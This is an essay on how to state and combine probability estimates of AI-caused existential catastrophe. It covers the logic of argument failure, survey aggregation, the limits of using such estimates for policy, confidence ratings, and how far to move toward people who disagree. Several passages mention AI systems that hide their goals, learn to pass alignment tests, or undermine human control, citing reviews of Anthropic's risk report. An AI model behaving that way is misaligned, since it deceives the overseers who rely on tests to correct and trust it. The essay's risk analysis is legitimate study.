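Careless use of the formula makes absurd claims look fairly likely. Suppose a stranger says that dropping a pencil will end the world. If a listener is only 99 percent sure of her argument that it won't, and puts the risk at 1 percent if that argument fails, the formula puts the chance that each dropped pencil ends the world at one in 10,000. That must be far too high, because people have dropped many more than 10,000 pencils and the world has not ended.

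Her mistake is to treat a 1 percent chance that the argument is wrong as a 1 percent risk of catastrophe. P(X|not A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument against it is wrong, and the failure of that argument isn't a reason to expect the catastrophe. The claim about the pencil has no mechanism behind it, and countless rival claims are just as plausible, so its probability should be tiny to begin with. If that probability is one in a trillion, a 1 percent doubt about the argument adds only one in 100 trillion to the risk.

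The same reasoning applies to lottery tickets. If a billion people each hold one ticket, Alexander is content to give any one of them a one in a billion chance of winning. Somebody may have rigged the draw, but there is no more reason to think they rigged it for that person than for anyone else.

Ord and colleagues answer the pencil objection differently, saying that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the expected losses cancel out. That explains why nobody needs to worry about pencils, but it doesn't establish how likely dropping one is to end the world. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers a related objection called Pascal's mugging, in which a claimed disaster is so large that even a tiny probability of it would justify forbidding almost anything. It replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. This won't persuade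 someone who thinks those probabilities are badly wrong.

The claim that AI will cause an existential catastrophe this century is much broader than the one about the pencil. It covers many routes, some with a mechanism that researchers can examine. A prediction that a named company's model will kill everyone on a particular Tuesday in 2031 would deserve a tiny prior (the probability before considering the argument). The broader claim is not one of a billion equally likely alternatives, so it deserves a higher prior. But the fact that it will either happen or not doesn't make it 50 percent likely.

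Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, shows why ignorance alone can't settle the risk estimate. He starts from the 6.25 percent risk estimated by Cappelen and colleagues' moderate optimist. Adding a fifth category, "stories nobody has thought of", at 50 percent cuts the risk to 3.1 percent. If that category contained four separate stories, each at 50 percent, the risk would be 0.39 percent. Grossi also gives a reason to raise the estimate. Some methods of oversight would rely on aligned AI, so they can't help if alignment has failed. Allowing for that lowers the chance of successful oversight from 50 to 25 percent and raises the risk to 9.4 percent.

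Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for giving the unknown stories a number or even a range, and probably none for the overall risk either. He is right that assigning 50 percent to whatever one doesn't know can produce almost any answer, depending on how one divides up the possibilities. But the formula can be useful without a precise figure. If the argument has a 1 percent chance of being flawed, and the risk in that case is only 0.39 percent, his lowest result, this would still add 39 in a million to an estimate of one in a million.

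### When 0.01 percent can be defended

Someone who puts the total risk at 0.01 percent must believe the second term of the formula is no larger than that. The table shows how sure they must be that their argument is sound, even assuming that a sound argument would mean no risk.

| Risk if the argument fails | Largest acceptable chance that it fails |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 |
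| 0.1% | 1 in 10 |

A long record of similar events can justify such a low probability, as it does for an eruption of the Yellowstone supervolcano. Even if one calculation were wrong, the estimate would still be low because huge eruptions are rare elsewhere.

Using several independent arguments can also reduce the chance of being wrong. If two arguments each have a 10 percent chance of failing, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail is only 1 percent. The analysis that Mangano co-wrote combined arguments in this way. Its first argument was that any black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, and then similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have proved harmless. If they lost their charge too, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or similar black holes would already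 have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

A skeptic about AI might argue that nobody will build superintelligence this century and that ordinary training would make it safe anyway. These count as two arguments only if they can fail separately. If both rest on the same belief about how AI systems learn, an error in that belief could defeat both.

A low probability is easier to defend when the question is narrow. A 10 percent risk spread evenly over a century is less than 0.01 percent in any one month, so even someone quite worried about AI could give a figure below 0.01 percent for next month. Someone who gives 0.01 percent for an existential catastrophe by 2100 needs to say what probability they would give if their main argument failed, and explain either why that probability would still be so low or why the argument is so unlikely to fail.

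### When each step is uncertain

People can also be unsure about the individual probabilities in an argument. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, and each step's true chance is equally likely to be 10 or 90 percent, depending on facts nobody knows yet. Learning one step's chance would not help anyone estimate the others.

| Steps with a 90% chance | Probability of this case | Risk of catastrophe |
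|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 8 | 0.1% |
| One | 3 in 8 | 0.9% |
| Two | 3 in 8 | 8.1% |
| All three | 1 in 8 | 72.9% |

The mean risk is 12.5 percent, the same as multiplying three 50 percent steps together. Yet the risk is below 1 percent in half the cases and about 73 percent in one case in eight. Low probabilities have a larger effect than high ones because a single 10 percent step cuts the risk by a factor of ten, while even a 100 percent step can't raise it.

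Alex Bates, whose background is in health economics, applied this idea to AI in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. The essay won a $25,000 third prize in a contest for challenges to Open Philanthropy's views on AI. Schukraft (2023) cautioned in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays.

Bates borrowed the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens when, by many estimates, the galaxy should be full of them. If a coin toss decided whether there were 10 billion alien civilizations or none, the average would be 5 billion, but finding none wouldn't be surprising.

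Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. The respondents answered a version of Carlsmith's questions that assumed AGI already existed and that left out cases where people deliberately use it to cause a catastrophe.

| Step, if the earlier ones happen | All 42 | The 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
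| Aligned AGI is much harder to build than misaligned AGI that still looks attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gains the means to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six | 18.7% | 29.6% |
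| Average answer when asked for the total directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. In each one, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random for every step and multiplied the six answers. More than half of the results were below 3 percent, while about one in twenty was 50 percent or higher. Bates concluded that the risk is probably below 3 percent, and gave 1.6 percent as the best single estimate.

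### Which average a decision needs

The mean of the simulated risks was about 9.7 percent. Bates got 1.6 percent by using the geometric mean of the odds. This method converts each of the 5,000 results to odds, multiplies them together, takes the 5,000th root and converts the answer back to a probability. Very low results affect it much more than they affect the ordinary mean. In the three-step example, it gives 3.2 percent, while the ordinary mean is 12.5 percent.

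Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Schukraft's announcement, argued that the headline should have been the mean. For example, an insurer that charged $3.20 for a promise to pay $100 if the three-step catastrophe happened would lose money, because the average payout is $12.50. The risk is below 1 percent in half the cases, but the insurer can't tell which case it is in, so it has to charge for the average. Anyone who has to act before finding out which case they are in has the same problem.

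Ted Sanders, whose own forecast of transformative AGI multiplied ten probabilities, questioned the comparison with aliens. He argued that the average number of civilizations and the probability that there are none are different quantities, so both can be high, whereas a probability of a probability reduces to a single probability. If there is a 50 percent chance that the risk is 1 percent and a 50 percent chance that it is 99 percent, the risk is 50 percent. Sanders found the essay more reasonable on a second reading, once he saw that Bates was using the geometric mean to combine different people's answers.

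Jaime Sevilla defended the geometric mean of odds for that purpose, citing its record in combining forecasts. He thought the main error was treating the answers to different steps as independent. Someone who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the others. Mixing different people's answers at random can therefore make the mean too low, just as ignoring the links between steps did for Maria.

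Bates tested this after a reader raised it. Keeping each respondent's six answers together gave a mean of 17.3 percent and a geometric mean of odds of 2.3 percent. Mixing answers across respondents cut the mean by almost half, to 9.7 percent, but switching from the mean to the geometric mean of odds made a bigger difference, lowering the mixed result from 9.7 to 1.6 percent. The spread in the simulations also comes from disagreement among 42 people, which is different from uncertainty about the facts. If all 42 had been equally unsure and answered 50 percent, the simulations would have shown no spread.

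Bates's argument is more convincing as advice about what to investigate. He compares the problem to buying a house in a neighborhood where the average chance of a fire is 10 percent a year, but houses wired by one electrician have a 50 percent chance and the rest have 1 percent. An owner who can't find out who did the wiring should still insure the house as a 10 percent risk, but should find out first if possible, because a house with a 50 percent risk needs new wiring and one with a 1 percent risk needs very little done. For AI, Bates suggested investigating whether alignment is easy and whether people could contain a powerful system that tried to take over. Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed most about those same two steps.

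## What a single number leaves out, and what can be stated instead

Some critics think that no probability of AI catastrophe should guide a government, however carefully people have averaged or corrected it. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest case for this view. They don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise or as a guide for companies, but they argue that governments have to justify burdensome rules to the people affected. For example, a ban on releasing AI models that anyone can download would restrict people who want to use them, and those people don't have to accept a forecaster's hunch as a reason for the ban.

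Narayanan and Kapoor looked for a firmer basis for the estimates. Car insurers can estimate risk from past accidents, and choosing a different set of accidents might change their estimate by 20 percent. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as comparisons, but none of these shows how likely superintelligence is or whether people would lose control of it. titotal adds that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and that a trend would describe only today's systems.

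Theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. No large asteroid has hit the Earth in recorded history, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from physics how rare large ones are. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government, so estimates of AI risk rest on judgment, and they vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at least a hundred times lower. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the numbers mostly reflect "how much different samples of participants fret about AI".

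On more practical grounds, Harford doubts that the "ritual exchange of P(doom) estimates" is a good way to start a conversation about regulating AI or preventing a disaster. He tells of planners at a mainframe computer maker who forecast world demand for computing power in millions of instructions per second. Even with a perfect forecast, they would not have known that much of the demand would be for laptops and game consoles. Similarly, someone who learns that a colleague's p(doom) is 10 percent still doesn't know what the colleague would do about it.

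### Deciding without a number

The usual reply is that people who have to act can't avoid probabilities. Suppose a government can spend $2 billion on a safeguard that is certain to prevent a $100 billion cyberattack. On expected cost alone, the safeguard is worth buying if the attack is more than 2 percent likely. A minister who refuses to discuss probabilities still has to decide whether to buy it. If she turns it down to save money, she is acting as though the attack is less than 2 percent likely.

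This argument is correct but limited. The minister's choice shows only whether she puts the probability above or below 2 percent, and Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the whole argument and still insist that the government owes the public a better justification than somebody's judgment.

Narayanan and Kapoor use some numbers themselves. They say that Lina Khan's 15 percent is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimist, which implies a threshold of around 0.015 percent. They also write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. One reader replied that a person who can't estimate the risk can't be confident that restrictions would raise it. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom, which is a reasonable political principle but has no bearing on how large the risk is.

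### What people hear in "unlikely"

Gold suggests warning people about AI without a made-up number. But people understand words for probability very differently. In 1951, Sherman Kent's office at the CIA wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Kent, whom Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* calls the father of intelligence analysis, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

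US intelligence agencies now have an official probability range for each term, but readers may not know it. Wintle and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people statements that used the official terms. Without guidance, readers' interpretations fell within the official range 32 percent of the time on average. Printing the range in brackets after the term raised this to 66 percent. Putting the ranges in a clickable table, or in a box that appeared when readers moved the mouse over the term, made little difference.

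Official definitions also conflict. "Very unlikely" means 5 to 20 percent to US intelligence agencies and 0 to 10 percent to the UN's climate panel. A 15 percent risk is therefore "very unlikely" to an intelligence analyst but not to a climate scientist. The analyst would call a 2 percent risk "almost no chance", though it is still "very unlikely" on the climate panel's scale.

Describing probabilities in words can also make an argument hard to check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls it "very unlikely" that the company's models have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Anthropic bases this on four supporting claims, two rated "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Several weaker judgments can add up to a stronger one if they rest on separate evidence. But readers can't test whether these four add up to "very unlikely" unless they know what percentages the words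 stand for.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested 407 national security professionals to see whether precise numbers bias readers, as defenders of vague words sometimes argue. Those who read numbers were less willing to support risky actions than those who read words, and more open to gathering further information. However, having to give numerical estimates of their own made the professionals more overconfident, especially those whose estimates were poor to begin with.

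### What two people at 5 percent can disagree about

A number is clearer than a word, but it leaves out how well the person giving it knows the subject. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) gives the example of an analyst who says a candidate has a 50 percent chance of winning an election. She may have studied the race closely and found it even, or she may know nothing about either candidate. The paper suggests that analysts describe how reliable their evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions differ, and how much new information could change the estimate.

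Suppose Nadia and Tom both think there is a 5 percent chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by the end of 2050. Researchers are about to publish a large study of whether tests can catch an AI system that hides its goals. Nadia and Tom both think there is a one in four chance that the results will be bad.

| | Nadia | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Several years of testing AI systems | Two articles that contradict each other |
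| Estimate if the study's results are bad | 6.5% | 17% |
| Estimate if the results are good | 4.5% | 1% |
| Assumption about government | A 60% chance that governments license the most powerful systems | No licensing |

Nadia and Tom both put the risk at 5 percent, but their different assumptions hide a disagreement. Nadia gives licensing a 60 percent chance, and her figure is the weighted average of a 2 percent risk with licensing and a 9.5 percent risk without it (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 9.5 = 5). Tom's figure assumes no licensing, and Nadia's estimate for that case is almost twice his.

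In standard decision theory, the quality of the evidence makes no difference to a choice that someone must make today, such as whether to insure the house whose wiring is unknown. But it affects whether to wait for more evidence, and Friedman and Zeckhauser think it also affects what a government can fairly impose on people. Similarly, a jury should not convict a man just because people like him are often guilty. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Friedman and Zeckhauser's framework and say that forecasts of AI catastrophe rest on weak evidence and that reasonable opinions about the risk vary widely.

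Some evidence suggests that audiences can take in this much detail. In Friedman and Zeckhauser's experiments, national security professionals responded separately to each of the three kinds of information when they judged high-stakes decisions. People recruited online, with no training as analysts, could also tell the three apart when they made their own political forecasts.

### Giving a range

Nadia could say "1 to 15 percent" instead of "5 percent", but she would need to explain what she means by the range. She might mean that reasonable people with her evidence could hold any view within it. Or she might mean that she has no single credence, only a set of them. In that case, she would buy a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens for less than $1, sell it for more than $15, and do neither at prices in between.

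Ranges can also confuse the people they are supposed to inform. In spring 2011, US officials debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Friedman and Zeckhauser report in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that estimates ran from 30 or 40 percent to 95 percent, and that President Obama found the discussion confusing. They argue that anyone can condense a range into a single, clearer estimate. For example, if Obama had thought 40, 60 and 95 percent equally credible, his probability should have been the average, 65 percent. The spread was still useful for deciding whether to wait for better intelligence.

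The philosopher Adam Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, objects that a person with a set of credences can end up refusing a guaranteed profit. Suppose her credence in a claim ranges from 10 to 80 percent. Someone offers her a bet that wins $15 if the claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, then a second bet that wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both would earn her $5 whatever happens. The first bet is favorable only if the claim's probability is below 60 percent, and the second only if it is above 40 percent. Anyone with a single credence would therefore accept at least one, but her range allows her to turn down both.

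Baron (2017), in *Uncertainty and Probability within Utilitarian Theory*, goes further and argues that the distinction between a known risk and an "ambiguous" one is only a matter of perception, and that a theory of choice doesn't need it. Even if he is right, a speaker can still use a range to show how much disagreement she considers reasonable. But if she widens it to avoid being wrong, to "between 0.01 and 60 percent" for example, it won't help anyone make a decision.

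### Adding a confidence rating

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, rates likelihood and confidence separately. Its likelihood scale runs from "exceptionally unlikely" (0 to 1 percent) to "virtually certain" (99 to 100 percent). Its confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on how good and how consistent the evidence is. On these scales, Nadia might call an AI catastrophe "very unlikely, medium confidence", while Tom would have to say "very unlikely, very low confidence".

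Rating confidence separately from probability can change a decision. In 2007 Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, briefed President George W. Bush about a suspected nuclear reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. As Friedman and Zeckhauser recount, Hayden had no doubt that the site belonged to a weapons program. But his analysts had found no plant to extract bomb fuel and no work on a warhead, so he could offer that judgment only with low confidence. Bush's policy allowed a preemptive strike only against an imminent threat, and he decided not to attack. If Hayden had given him only a single figure of, say, 95 percent, Bush would not have learned about the gaps in the evidence.

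The climate panel's scales would need some changes to be useful for AI. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers everything from 0 to 1 percent, so the superforecasters' 0.38 percent for extinction by 2100 and David Thorstad's total of 2 in 10 million would get the same label. A "low" confidence rating is also ambiguous, since it could mean that there is hardly any evidence or that there is plenty and it conflicts. Friedman and Zeckhauser similarly criticize American intelligence guidelines for counting sources, even though one decisive source can be enough.

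### Agreement with Anthropic on weak evidence

A recent review of Anthropic's safety claims shows why it helps to state likelihood and confidence separately. In its August 2026 report, the company said that, as of mid-July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the rating as their best guess, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

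If both sides had only published a percentage, the review would have looked like an endorsement. The reviewers thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and they gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. That reason matters for future models. A risk that is low because training has given models safe goals might stay low as they improve, but one that is low because the models are too weak will probably rise. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale.

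The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication, though it made no redactions. The internal version included examples missing from the public one, which led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similarly mixed verdict on a different danger. It agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains that a firmer verdict is hard to reach because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine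 human control, and a model that does well on alignment tests may simply have learned to do well on them. She thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

### Saying what would move the figure

Philosophers call an estimate resilient if new evidence would barely change it. Suppose a mechanic has found 1 faulty part among 20 from one factory and 100 among 2,000 from another. Both failure rates are 5 percent. If the next part from each factory is faulty, the first factory's rate rises to 2 in 21, or 9.5 percent, while the second's rises only to 5.05 percent.

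Nobody can count AI catastrophes like this, but a forecaster can say how she would respond to a particular piece of evidence, as Nadia and Tom did with the study. Before the study comes out, the average of a person's possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is, should equal the present estimate. Tom's estimates meet this condition, because a one-in-four chance of 17 percent and a three-in-four chance of 1 percent average to his present 5 percent. If he had said 17 percent after bad results and 5 percent after good ones, the average would have been 8 percent, and he would have had no reason to wait for the study before raising his estimate.

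This method is weak because people have to predict their own reactions. Carlsmith's original estimate of 5 percent implied that he would be fairly calm about machines better than any human at science and strategy, but when he imagined meeting one, he expected to be less calm. An estimate's resilience also depends on which evidence the speaker chooses. An estimate that would hardly change after one more test of today's models might change a great deal after a serious accident.

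### Figures for named scenarios

Conditional figures make the assumptions behind an overall number explicit, so others can question them. The LEAP experts gave separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress, and Nadia does the same for futures with and without licensing. Someone who thinks licensing is only 10 percent likely can still accept her estimates of 2 percent with it and 9.5 percent without it, and get a total of 8.75 percent.

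But the gap between these conditional figures, 2 and 9.5 percent, need not mean that licensing would cut the risk by 7.5 points. Perhaps only careful and cooperative governments would agree to license AI, and they would have kept it fairly safe in other ways. The gap can also understate the effect of licensing. If governments license AI only after a frightening accident, the worlds with licensing are also those where AI has turned out to be dangerous, so the risk could be higher with licensing than without it, even if licensing helps.

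Three yes-or-no questions, such as whether progress is rapid, whether governments license AI and whether one company is far ahead, already produce eight scenarios. Few people have a separate opinion about the risk of catastrophe in each, so it's better to choose the one or two questions that matter most.

### Belief and plausibility

Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks that a single probability mixes up randomness and ignorance. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), he asks readers to imagine that a die has six sides but they have seen only three of them. One has a star and two are blank. The other three could have anything on them.

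What is the chance of rolling a star? Lohn gives three answers, each to a slightly different question:

- Belief is the weight of the evidence in favor. Only one side definitely has a star, so belief is 1/6, or about 17 percent.
- Plausibility is what remains after removing the evidence against. Two sides are definitely blank, so plausibility is 4/6, or about 67 percent.
- Probability depends on a guess about the unseen sides. If they resemble the ones on view, a third of them have stars, so the probability is 1/3, or about 33 percent.

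To apply this to AI, Lohn divides a person's view into certainty that catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I), which add up to 1. For the die, these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Then

belief = C,

plausibility = 1 − N,

probability = C / (C + N).

Nadia and Tom differ widely on this measure. Nadia might choose 0.04 for catastrophe, 0.76 against and 0.20 for ignorance. Tom, who knows much less, might choose 0.005, 0.095 and 0.90. Both have a probability of 5 percent, but Nadia's plausibility is 24 percent and Tom's is 90.5 percent. Hers is lower because she has found good reasons to expect safety, while Tom has hardly any reasons for either outcome.

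The same arithmetic shows how people can agree about the case for catastrophe and still give very different probabilities, because they disagree about the case for safety. Lohn considers a study in which a skeptical group put the risk of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.1 percent and a concerned group put it at 25 percent. Both groups could have a belief in catastrophe of just 0.05 percent, if the skeptics put 49.95 percent on the case against it and the concerned group put only 0.15 percent there. Lohn doesn't claim that the groups thought this. The concerned group's reasons, such as the history of more intelligent species driving others extinct, suggest that its belief in catastrophe was higher.

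The example also shows a problem with converting these quantities into a probability. The concerned group's 25 percent would come entirely from the 0.2 percent of the question that they claimed to know something about. If they split their ignorance evenly between catastrophe and safety, their probability would be almost 50 percent. For the die, an even split gives 5/12, or 42 percent, instead of 33 percent.

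Combining experts' estimates is harder still. Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15 and 20 percent certain of catastrophe. If both assign the rest of their belief to ignorance, their combined belief in catastrophe is 32 percent, the chance that at least one is right (1 − 0.85 × 0.8). If they instead assign the rest to there being no catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4.2 percent and another gives 3 percent. Lohn admits that this variation is an important shortcoming. He also warns that people may be worse at estimating belief and plausibility than probability, because they have had less practice.

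Plausibility can also be high for anything that nobody has studied enough to rule out, so reporting Tom's 90.5 percent as a forecast would be a mistake. Lohn's practical advice doesn't depend on the mathematics. He wants policymakers to keep asking experts for a probability, and then to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong it is that it won't.

### A complete statement

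Nobody needs all of these methods at once. A short paragraph can include the outcome, the deadline, the main conditions, a range and the crux. Nadia's might read:

> I put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by the end of 2050 at 5 percent. I mean human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, whether through misuse or through AI systems that pursue their own goals. I think there is a 60 percent chance that governments will license the most powerful systems. My figure is 2 percent if they do and 9.5 percent if they don't. Most of my evidence comes from today's systems, which are much weaker than the ones I worry about, and somebody who knew everything I know could reasonably say anything from 1 to 15 percent. My estimate depends most on whether tests can catch a system that hides its goals. If I were sure they could, I would say 1 percent, and if I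 were sure they couldn't, 12. The new study won't settle that, but bad results would move me to 6.5 percent and good ones to 4.5.

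## How far to move toward people who disagree

Suppose Nadia publishes her 5 percent estimate, and a colleague who has tested the same AI systems and read the same research replies that it should be 0.5 percent. She could keep her estimate, adopt his or settle somewhere in between. Economists and philosophers have argued about this choice since the 1970s, mostly without AI in mind.

### Aumann's theorem

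Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to disagree* that two people with the same priors must give an event the same probability if their current probabilities for it are common knowledge. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, both know that they both know it, and so on without end.

In a card game, a dealer draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and Priya and Leo each estimate the chance that it is the 1 or the 4. The dealer tells Priya whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and tells Leo only whether it is the 4. Both know these rules. The card is the 1. Priya hears that it is low, so she says 1/2. Leo hears that it isn't the 4, which leaves three cards, so he says 1/3.

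Each could have worked out the other's estimate in advance, but before Leo speaks, he can't be sure that Priya knows his. If the card were the 3, she would have heard "high" and would think Leo might have seen the 4. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) stresses that two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree, as long as the probabilities aren't common knowledge.

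Leo's announcement of 1/3 rules out the 4. If the card were the 3, Priya would now drop to 0. She repeats 1/2 instead, so Leo concludes the card is the 1 or the 2 and moves to 1/2. They now agree, though neither has told the other what the dealer said.

The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson argue that a person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows (quoted in Econlib, 2015). On this view, Nadia should treat her colleague's 0.5 percent estimate as evidence even if he gives no reasons for it.

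Aumann's proof needs more than a shared prior. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) lists assumptions he left unstated. For example, it must be common knowledge that the two people have the same prior and that both revise it by the rules of conditional probability.

People who nearly meet the conditions for agreement should nearly agree. Suppose Nadia and her colleague share a prior but are only 95 percent sure of each other's estimates, 95 percent sure that the other is that sure, and so on. *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (2025) describes a theorem that limits the gap between their estimates to 5 percentage points. That limit is tight for estimates near 50 percent but loose for small probabilities. Nadia's 5 percent and her colleague's 0.5 percent fall within it, even though her estimate is ten times her colleague's.

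### Equal weight and its critics

Aumann's theorem is about people who reason perfectly, but Nadia might have made a mistake, and her colleague's reply is a reason to suspect she did. Philosophers discuss this problem in terms of "epistemic peers", which Kelly (2006) uses to mean people who are equal in general virtues such as intelligence and thoroughness, and who have seen the same evidence and arguments on the question.

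Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that a person should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as their own. David Christensen defends a similar view with the example of a restaurant bill. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic calculate each person's share, and one gets $43 and the other $45. Until they check, neither has any reason to assume that the other made the mistake.

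Elga argues that rejecting the view has an absurd consequence. Suppose Nadia and her colleague disagree about 100 questions and never learn the answers. If she could favor her own side each time, she would conclude that he was wrong about most of them and that she was therefore the better judge, without having checked any of the answers.

The idea can also apply to advisers who aren't equals. Sherman describes Elga's rule as an average that weights each probability by one's confidence in its source. If Nadia trusted her colleague twice as much as herself, she would give his probability two thirds of the weight and end up at 2 percent.

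Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, objects that giving both views equal weight ignores what the evidence supports. Suppose the evidence supports Nadia's 5 percent, and her colleague got 0.5 percent by misreading a study. Under equal weight, both should move to 2.75 percent, and both are equally reasonable once they get there. Kelly thinks Nadia should move less than her colleague, because her original reasoning was sound and that still counts. He calls this the Total Evidence View, since it takes into account both the original evidence and the peer's disagreement.

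Kelly is right that compromising with a mistaken view doesn't make it reasonable. But his view is hard to apply, because Nadia and her colleague each believe the other misread the evidence. His view mainly gives them a reason to look for the error before they split the difference.

Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that the equal weight rule also undermines itself. Some capable philosophers reject it, so anyone who accepts it and considers them peers has to become less confident in it. This is a good reason not to treat the rule as certain, but it doesn't show that Nadia should ignore her colleague.

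### Where AI disputes break the conditions

People who argue about AI often seem to start from different priors. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, those who gave AI a high probability of causing disaster also tended to give high probabilities for engineered diseases and nuclear war. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger suggests that some people see the world as fragile and others as resilient. He also suggests that people may expect AI to make the other dangers worse, in which case the correlation would come from a belief about AI.

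*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) also treats the assumption of identical priors as problematic. *The Complexity of Agreement* gives a reply to this kind of objection. If two people's priors differ, something must have caused the difference, and if the cause was their different experiences, they may have had the same prior before those experiences. Even if that is true, it doesn't help much in an argument, because nobody can convey 30 years of experience as a list of facts.

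There is also no agreed test of who is a peer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the tournament's near-term questions. These early results don't settle whether a forecasting record or knowledge of the subject matters more.

Elga thinks that people in messy disputes rarely regard each other as peers. In his example, Ann and Beth are at opposite ends of politics and disagree about abortion. Ann admires Beth's intelligence, but thinks Beth is wrong about many related questions, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about this one. Someone who thinks a skeptic is wrong about AI progress, alignment and governments likewise won't expect the skeptic's p(doom) to be right. But people can use this reasoning to dismiss anybody. *Disagreements, Philosophical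 and Otherwise* warns that the equal weight view becomes trivial if people can refuse to treat anyone who rejects their reasoning as a peer.

Counting how many people hold each view doesn't help decide how far to move, because people on both sides choose whether to take part. Three superforecasters told Karger that they didn't want to join the forecasting tournament because they thought the experts were wrong. He also suspects that some of the most worried experts stayed away because they preferred to spend the time reducing the risks. The tournament may therefore have missed the most extreme people on both sides.

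### Halfway on which scale?

Someone who decides to move halfway toward another person's estimate still has to choose a scale for measuring halfway. The choice makes a large difference for two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. One group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12 percent, and the other put it at 20 percent.

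Linear pooling takes the plain average:

(0.12 + 20) / 2 = 10.1 percent.

Geometric pooling, the method Bates used on the simulated risks, takes the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 0.12 percent is odds of 1 to 832, and 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4. The square root of 832 × 4 is about 58, so the pooled odds are 1 to 58, or 1.7 percent.

| Estimates | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
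|---|---|---|
| 0.12% and 20% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 0.12% and 40% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| 0.0001% and 20% | 10.0% | 0.05% |
| 10%, 25% and 70% | 35% | 31% |

The last row comes from *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021), which uses the example of a meteorologist with three conflicting hurricane models. The plain average and the geometric mean are nearly equal in that row, but they differ much more when one estimate is tiny. If the skeptics' estimate drops from 0.12 percent to one in a million, the plain average hardly changes, while the geometric mean falls by a factor of 34.

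The plain average suits someone who thinks one of the two groups is right but has no idea which, like the insurer who had to charge for the average payout.

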